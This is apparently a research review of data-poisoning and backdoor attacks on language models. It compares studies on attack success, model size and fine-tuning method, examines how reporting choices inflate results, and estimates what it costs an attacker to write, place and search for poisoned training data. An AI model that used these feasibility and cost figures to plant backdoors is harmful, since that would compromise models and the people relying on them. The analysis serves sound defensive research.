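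When models were asked to write medium-length poems, the payload appeared in 38.8% of answers on average, and in 91.5% for the best of the 192 combinations of model and poison. On two story-writing tasks, the averages were 22% and 12%. Five mentions in each poisoned example were about twice as effective as one, and poisoning was less effective when the answers were longer. In some cases the models learned a general rule. The poisoned examples for one category contained seven different years, but the models mentioned 39 different years on average.

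An attack's success on one task did not reliably predict its success on another. Sun and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the poem results to predict whether an attack's success would be high, medium or low. It was right 71% of the time for models it had not seen, but only 48% and 38% of the time on the two story tasks. A version that also used the length of each task's input was right 75% and 83% of the time on those two tasks, but three tasks are too few to show that this would work in general.

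### Why the benchmarks disagree about size

After controlling for the other factors, Sun and colleagues found a correlation of 0.05 between model size and attack success, which could easily be due to chance. This seems to conflict with Bowen and colleagues' finding that larger models generally learned more from poisoned fine-tuning data.

Different statistical methods may explain part of the conflict. Bowen and colleagues allowed for differences between model families, while Sun and colleagues pooled the families and sorted the models into three size groups, so differences between families could have hidden a trend with size. In their Qwen 2 models, average success on the poem task rose from 30% at 3 billion parameters to 52% at 14 billion, then fell to 48% at 32 billion.

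Bowen and colleagues noticed only after seeing their results that Gemma 2 was the exception. In the poem task, the attack's success rate on Gemma 2 also fell with model size, from 38% to 36%, and Fu and colleagues' figures for mentions fell from 11 to 9 points. These differences are small, and the larger Gemma 2 model lost more quality than the smaller one, so these results only weakly support the original observation.

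The training method made a much bigger difference than size. Most of Sun and colleagues' experiments used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The average success rate was 43.1% with LoRA and 4.7% when training changed all the parameters. The researchers think LoRA concentrates the poison's influence. But they also used a learning rate ten times higher with LoRA, and Souly and colleagues had found that a higher learning rate greatly reduces the number of poisoned examples needed.

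Muhamed and colleagues used LoRA for their main experiments, as did Fu and colleagues, so the results may not carry over to a company that trains all of a model's parameters. But training all the parameters isn't a reliable defence. Muhamed and colleagues did so in their shopping-agent test, and their best poison set still succeeded 91% of the time.

### How reporting changes the apparent result

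The 38.8% average and the 91.5% maximum for poems come from the same experiments. The average is more useful for estimating how a typical attack would do, and the maximum for estimating the risk from an attacker who can try many versions.

Choosing the best result also tends to select for luck. Suppose that 16 versions of an attack all have a true success rate of 50%, and researchers test each one 10 times. Each version has a 5.5% chance of succeeding at least 8 times, so the chance that at least one of the 16 does is 1 − 0.945¹⁶, or about 60%. The team could easily report a success rate of 80% or more for an attack that works only half the time. Sun and colleagues used 500 test prompts for each result, which greatly reduces this kind of luck, but the training seed could still shift a result by several percentage points.

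Counting a prompt as a success if any of several answers succeeds has a similar effect. With 32 independent answers per prompt (pass@32), a 1% success rate per answer becomes 28%, a 5% rate becomes 81% and a 10% rate becomes 97%.

It is much harder to work out from pass@32 how often an agent obeyed the trigger. The agent study's highest average, 92.7%, could have come from an agent that obeyed in anywhere from 3% of its answers, if each successful prompt worked once in 32 tries, to 93%, if each worked every time. The true figure was 51%. Hu and colleagues report both measures in full, but in their abstract they call the 92% an attack success rate without mentioning the 32 tries.

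Researchers also have to decide whether to test random poison or search for the most effective poison. Muhamed and colleagues' range of 3% to 80% shows how much this choice can matter when the poison set is very small. A random set shows what a careless attacker could expect, but measuring what an attacker could do after hundreds of training runs requires a selected set.

The amount of clean data can change how model size appears to affect an attack. Suppose a backdoor always needs 250 poisoned documents, whatever the size of the model. One team trains a small model on 10 million documents and a large one on 100 million, and poisons 0.001% of each dataset. The attack fails on the small model, which gets 100 poisoned documents, and works on the large one, which gets 1,000, so the team concludes that larger models are more vulnerable. A second team, whose measurements are just as correct, gives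 both models 250 poisoned documents and concludes that size makes no difference.

Definitions of success also differ. Fu and colleagues subtracted the rate at which an unpoisoned model mentioned the target, so that ordinary mentions didn't count as successes. Sun and colleagues searched for exact words, so they would have missed "Guatemalan" when the target was Guatemala.

### Code, seeds and secrecy

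The table shows what another team would have to work with.

| Study | Code and data | Random seeds | Repeated by others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Code withheld | Three for each pretraining set-up | Partly: *TARE* found the same levelling-off at 250 documents in a different set-up |
| Hu and colleagues | Code public | Three at a poison rate of 0.1%, one at lower rates | None known |
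| Muhamed and colleagues | Code and candidate examples public, finished poison sets and poisoned models withheld | Five for the mini-batch tests | None known |
| Fu and colleagues | Code public | No number in the main text | None known |
| Sun and colleagues | Code and settings public | Three for three of the models, one for the rest | None known |

The main experiments by Muhamed and colleagues had less need of repeated seeds, because full-batch training is reproducible.

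The studies are also less independent than the table suggests. Javier Rando and Nicholas Carlini worked on both the 250-document study and the agent study, and Matthew Jagielski worked on both the agent study and *Pick Your Poison*. People who work together are more likely to share assumptions and methods, though this doesn't make their results wrong.

Souly and colleagues withheld their code for safety reasons. Nobody can take back a working attack tool once it is published, and a developer can't easily remove poison from a model that has already learned from it. But without the code, other researchers have to rebuild the experiment from its description. If their results differ, they can't easily tell whether the original finding was wrong or their poison was different.

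Secrecy probably makes little difference here to either attackers or researchers. The gibberish poison is simple to make, and an attacker's main problem is getting it into the training data. Researchers who want to repeat the work mostly lack computing power, not code.

Muhamed and colleagues argue for releasing code because many defences look stronger than they are, having been tested only against weak poison, and because companies already fine-tune models on untrusted data. Their code could help an attacker more than the gibberish poison would, since it automates a search that the attacker would otherwise have to design. To limit the risk, they released the candidate examples without triggers and withheld the finished poison sets. In one experiment, the harmful command also pointed to a web domain that nobody can register. The compromise seems reasonable because other researchers can test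 the method without getting a ready-made attack.

Another option is to publish a finished model with a harmless backdoor, as the Gaperon team did. Anyone can then test the trigger or try to remove the backdoor without repeating the pretraining. But they can't learn from that model whether less poison would have been enough.

Published code doesn't help much when the attacked model is commercial and its owner withdraws it. Once OpenAI closes its fine-tuning service, nobody outside the company will be able to repeat the experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o.

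## What an attack costs, and what it costs to test one

An attacker who poisons pretraining data pays to write the poison, get it onto web pages and perhaps search for the most effective version. The developer, unaware of the poison, pays to train the model. Researchers who want to test the attack have to pay for the training themselves.

By the estimates below, training a 13-billion-parameter model on the 250 gibberish documents alone costs about 7 cents in computation. But a test of the attack means little unless the model also trains on the other 260 billion tokens, which costs around $41,000.

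### The price of a training run

The formula C = 6ND gives the number of operations in a training run. Converting that to dollars requires the speed and rental price of a GPU, the kind of chip that does most AI training. Hu and colleagues pretrained their 4-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens in 4.5 days, using 16 of NVIDIA's H200 GPUs. The run took 1,728 GPU-hours and 2.4 × 10²¹ operations, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per GPU-hour.

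The H100, which has the same peak speed as the H200 but less memory, had a market rent of $2.82 an hour as of early 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. Training therefore costs about $2 per 10¹⁸ operations. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025) lists rents from $1.49 to $6.98 an hour, so the real cost of any run below could be from about half to two and a half times the estimate.

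| Training run | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest agent of Hu and colleagues | 4 billion | 100 billion | 2.4 × 10²¹ | $4,900 |
| Largest model of Souly and colleagues | 13 billion | 260 billion | 2.0 × 10²² | $41,000 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ | $640,000 |
| A 13-billion model trained as heavily as LLM-jp-4 | 13 billion | 16 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | $2.5 million |
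| Inkling | 41 billion active | 45 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | $22 million |
| A dense, Chinchilla-optimal model | 1 trillion | 21.2 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | $260 million |

OpenAI doesn't publish enough to do this calculation for GPT-6 Astra, so Inkling, a large model from the company Thinking Machines, stands in for it. According to Doubleword's *Inkling*, the model has 975 billion parameters, uses 41 billion of them to process each token, and was trained on more than 45 trillion tokens of text, images and audio. The best closed models may have taken far more computation to train.

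These figures leave out staff, failed runs and storage. They also hold only if the GPUs are available at the market rent. Inkling's training would occupy about 3,700 of them for three months, and SemiAnalysis listed on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April 2026. A buyer would probably need a long contract, typically with a quarter of the price paid in advance.

### Why the evidence stops at small models

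Souly and colleagues pretrained 72 models using about 2.5 × 10²³ operations in total, which is less than training GPT-3 took and would cost roughly $510,000 at these prices. The nine largest models account for nearly three quarters of that total. Nine training runs at Inkling's scale would cost about $200 million.

The main experiment in the agent study had 36 poisoned pretraining runs, which took about 34,000 GPU-hours, or $97,000. Hu and colleagues used only one random seed at lower doses of poison, citing limited computing power. An outsider is more likely to achieve these lower doses.

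All three stages of post-training for the 4-billion-parameter agent took about 100 GPU-hours, or 6% of what pretraining took. The compute required is therefore a poor reason for a pretraining study to omit it, at least when post-training is done at this small, academic scale.

Researchers can save much more compute by starting from somebody else's half-trained model. In one experiment on Pythia, Souly and colleagues ran 300 training steps instead of the full 143,000, or about 0.2%. But a run this short can't show how a backdoor develops over the whole of training.

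A developer could test a very large model for almost nothing by adding a harmless backdoor to a training run it was going to pay for anyway. Training Inkling on 250 extra documents would have cost about 20 cents. The Gaperon team did something similar with its own models. A company might not want a known backdoor in its product, and one run wouldn't show how much results vary between seeds. But one result from a leading company would be better evidence about frontier models than a dozen more small experiments.

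### A few hundred simple documents

The 250 gibberish documents contained 420,000 tokens. An attacker can generate gibberish for free on any computer, but might use a paid language model to write readable text. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Pricing* listed rates from $0.40 per million output tokens for GPT-5 nano to $50 for GPT-6 Astra, with a 50% discount for batch jobs. At the full rates, generating 420,000 tokens would cost between 17 cents and $21, plus the cost of instructions to the model and discarded drafts.

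Some of the documents won't reach the training data. The rates Graf and colleagues measured for comment sections imply that about 1 in 25 comments on suitable pages would survive extraction and filtering. If the same rate held for these longer documents and the attacker wrote a new text for every attempt, the writing would cost $4 to $525.

The whole bill is roughly

cost = (n ÷ s) × (w + p),

where n is the number of documents that must reach the corpus, s is the share of placed documents that do, w is the cost of writing one and p is the cost of placing one. With n = 250 and s = 1/25, the attacker has to place 6,250 documents. The writing cost w is at most about 8 cents. If p were one cent, placement would add about $60 to the bill, and if it were $10, placement would add $62,500.

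Both values of p are invented, because there is no reliable price for placing text where a crawler will collect it and a moderator won't delete it. The $60 attack is not a guide to this price, since it involved expired web addresses in an image dataset. There is also no reliable price for bribing a contractor or for the risk of getting caught. An estimate that leaves out p can make an attack look nearly free when most of its cost is unknown.

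### A tenth of a per cent of 15 trillion tokens

Suppose instead that an attack needs a poison rate of 0.1%, as earlier research assumed, and the corpus has 15 trillion tokens. The attacker then needs 15 billion tokens of poison, which would cost $6,000 to $750,000 to write. A government or a large criminal group could afford that.

Placing the poisoned text on the web would be much harder. At about 50 tokens per comment, 300 million poisoned comments would have to survive. If 1 in 25 did, the attacker would have to post 7.5 billion. At a cent each, that would cost $75 million, if the web even had enough suitable pages. Longer documents would require fewer placements, but at 1,680 tokens each, nearly 9 million would still have to survive.

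### A search of 200 to 1,500 training runs

An attacker who searches for strong poison by trial and error also has to pay for some training. Muhamed and colleagues report that a search with 1,500 short runs on an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 76 GPU-hours. They price this at $75 to $150, which implies a rent of $1 to $2 per GPU-hour. At $2.82 per GPU-hour, the search costs about $210.

The larger models in the table are priced by the token. Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* listed $4.84 per million training tokens for Kimi-K2.6, which has a trillion parameters, and $32 for Kimi-K3.1-Pro, which has 2.8 trillion. The Kimi-K2.5 model used in the original experiment is no longer available there. The estimates assume the same 202 examples and ten passes as that experiment, with 100 to 500 tokens per example. They leave out the cost of testing each model, which should be small in comparison.

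| Search | One run | 200 runs | 1,500 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion, short runs | 3 minutes | $28 | $210 |
| Llama, 8 billion, larger runs | 40 minutes | $380 | $2,800 |
| Shopping agent, 4 billion | 36 minutes | $340 | $2,500 |
| Kimi-K2.6, 1 trillion | 0.2–1 million tokens | $200–$980 | $1,500–$7,300 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro, 2.8 trillion | 0.2–1 million tokens | $1,300–$6,500 | $9,700–$48,000 |

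The times for Llama cover only training and measuring the loss on the payload. If the model also has to write answers so that the attacker can measure the success rate, a 40-minute run takes about three hours. Doing this for all 1,500 larger runs would cost about $12,700.

These prices rise more slowly than model size. Training Kimi-K2.6 costs 11 times as much per token as training an 8-billion-parameter model on the same service, although Kimi-K2.6 has 125 times as many parameters. This is because Thinking Machines charges for mixture-of-experts models by their active parameters, and Kimi-K2.6 uses 32 billion at a time.

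A $210 search that lets the attacker use 50 fewer poisoned examples saves money only if each example would have cost more than about $4 to write and place. A search over 200 full pretraining runs at Inkling's scale would cost about $4.5 billion.

The research cost far more than one search. Muhamed and colleagues used 5,000 to 8,000 GPU-hours for the experiments they reported, and preliminary work roughly doubled that, for a total of $28,000 to $45,000. An attacker can stop at the first poison set that works well enough, but researchers also need to compare it with other methods, models and payloads.

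### If the attack needs more poison

The low estimate for a few hundred documents assumes that the number of poisoned documents stays constant as the training data grows. The next table shows the cost of writing enough poison for a 15-trillion-token corpus under three scaling rules. For the first payload, the calculation starts from 250 documents in 260 billion tokens. For the second, it starts from the 100 million tokens of poison that Hu and colleagues mixed into 100 billion. At that dose, their largest agent obeyed the ordinary trigger about half the time.

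| If the poison needed… | Gibberish | An agent's command |
|---|---|---|
| stays the same | 420,000 tokens, $0.17–$21 | 100 million tokens, $40–$5,000 |
| grows with the square root of the data | 3.2 million tokens, $1.30–$160 | 1.2 billion tokens, $490–$61,000 |
| grows in proportion to the data | 24 million tokens, $10–$1,200 | 15 billion tokens, $6,000–$750,000 |

The figures in the agent column are not minimums, because nobody has found the smallest dose that works reliably. Nobody has measured a dose for payloads more complex than a fixed command.

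Even the highest figure is only about 3% of the estimated cost of training Inkling, so the cost of writing the documents is unlikely to stop a well-funded attacker under any of these rules, but the cost of placing them could. The agent documents averaged about 200 tokens, so 15 billion tokens would be 75 million documents, compared with 250 in the cheapest case. At a hypothetical $1 per surviving document, placement would cost $75 million instead of $250.

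The 0.1% case assumes that the amount of poison grows in proportion to the data, so tripling the corpus to 45 trillion tokens would triple the cost of the attack. The cost of finding an attack by trial and error depends mainly on the length of each run. More clean data makes the runs longer, and a complex behaviour can take longer to test. The shopping agent's runs took 36 minutes each, partly because the agent had to shop in a simulated store.

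### What cheaper AI changes

Cheaper text generation helps most with the largest doses. OpenAI still lists a 2023 version of GPT-4 at $60 per million output tokens, 150 times the price of GPT-5 nano. At the GPT-4 price, 15 billion tokens of poison would cost $900,000 rather than $6,000. For 250 documents, the saving is about $25, which is unlikely to affect an attacker's plans.

The price of training has not been falling as steadily. Muhamed and colleagues expect cheaper fine-tuning to put searches within reach of more attackers, and over the long run they are probably right. In SemiAnalysis's index, the rent for an H100 fell from $6.62 an hour in late 2023 to $2.79 in July 2025, then levelled off. Sarı reports in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* that the median rent for the newest GPUs rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, although newer chips also do more work per hour.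 Huynh (2026) reports in *Tinker Model Pricing* that Thinking Machines raised its training prices by about 10% and its prices for generating text by about 50% in July 2026, and that the company blamed the cost of computing.

Cheap text processing also helps developers, who can use it to screen or rewrite their training data, though neither would catch all the poison. GPT-5 nano costs $0.05 per million input tokens, so screening a 15-trillion-token corpus would cost $750,000, about as much as writing the most expensive poison in the table. Rewriting the corpus at the same length would add $6 million. A company that runs its own models would probably pay less than these list prices.

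Cheaper AI doesn't give an attacker more web pages to write on or make a backdoor more likely to survive post-training. It also may not bring researchers closer to testing frontier models, because researchers can afford larger experiments but companies can also afford larger models. Training Inkling took about 550 times as much computation as training the largest model that Souly and colleagues poisoned.
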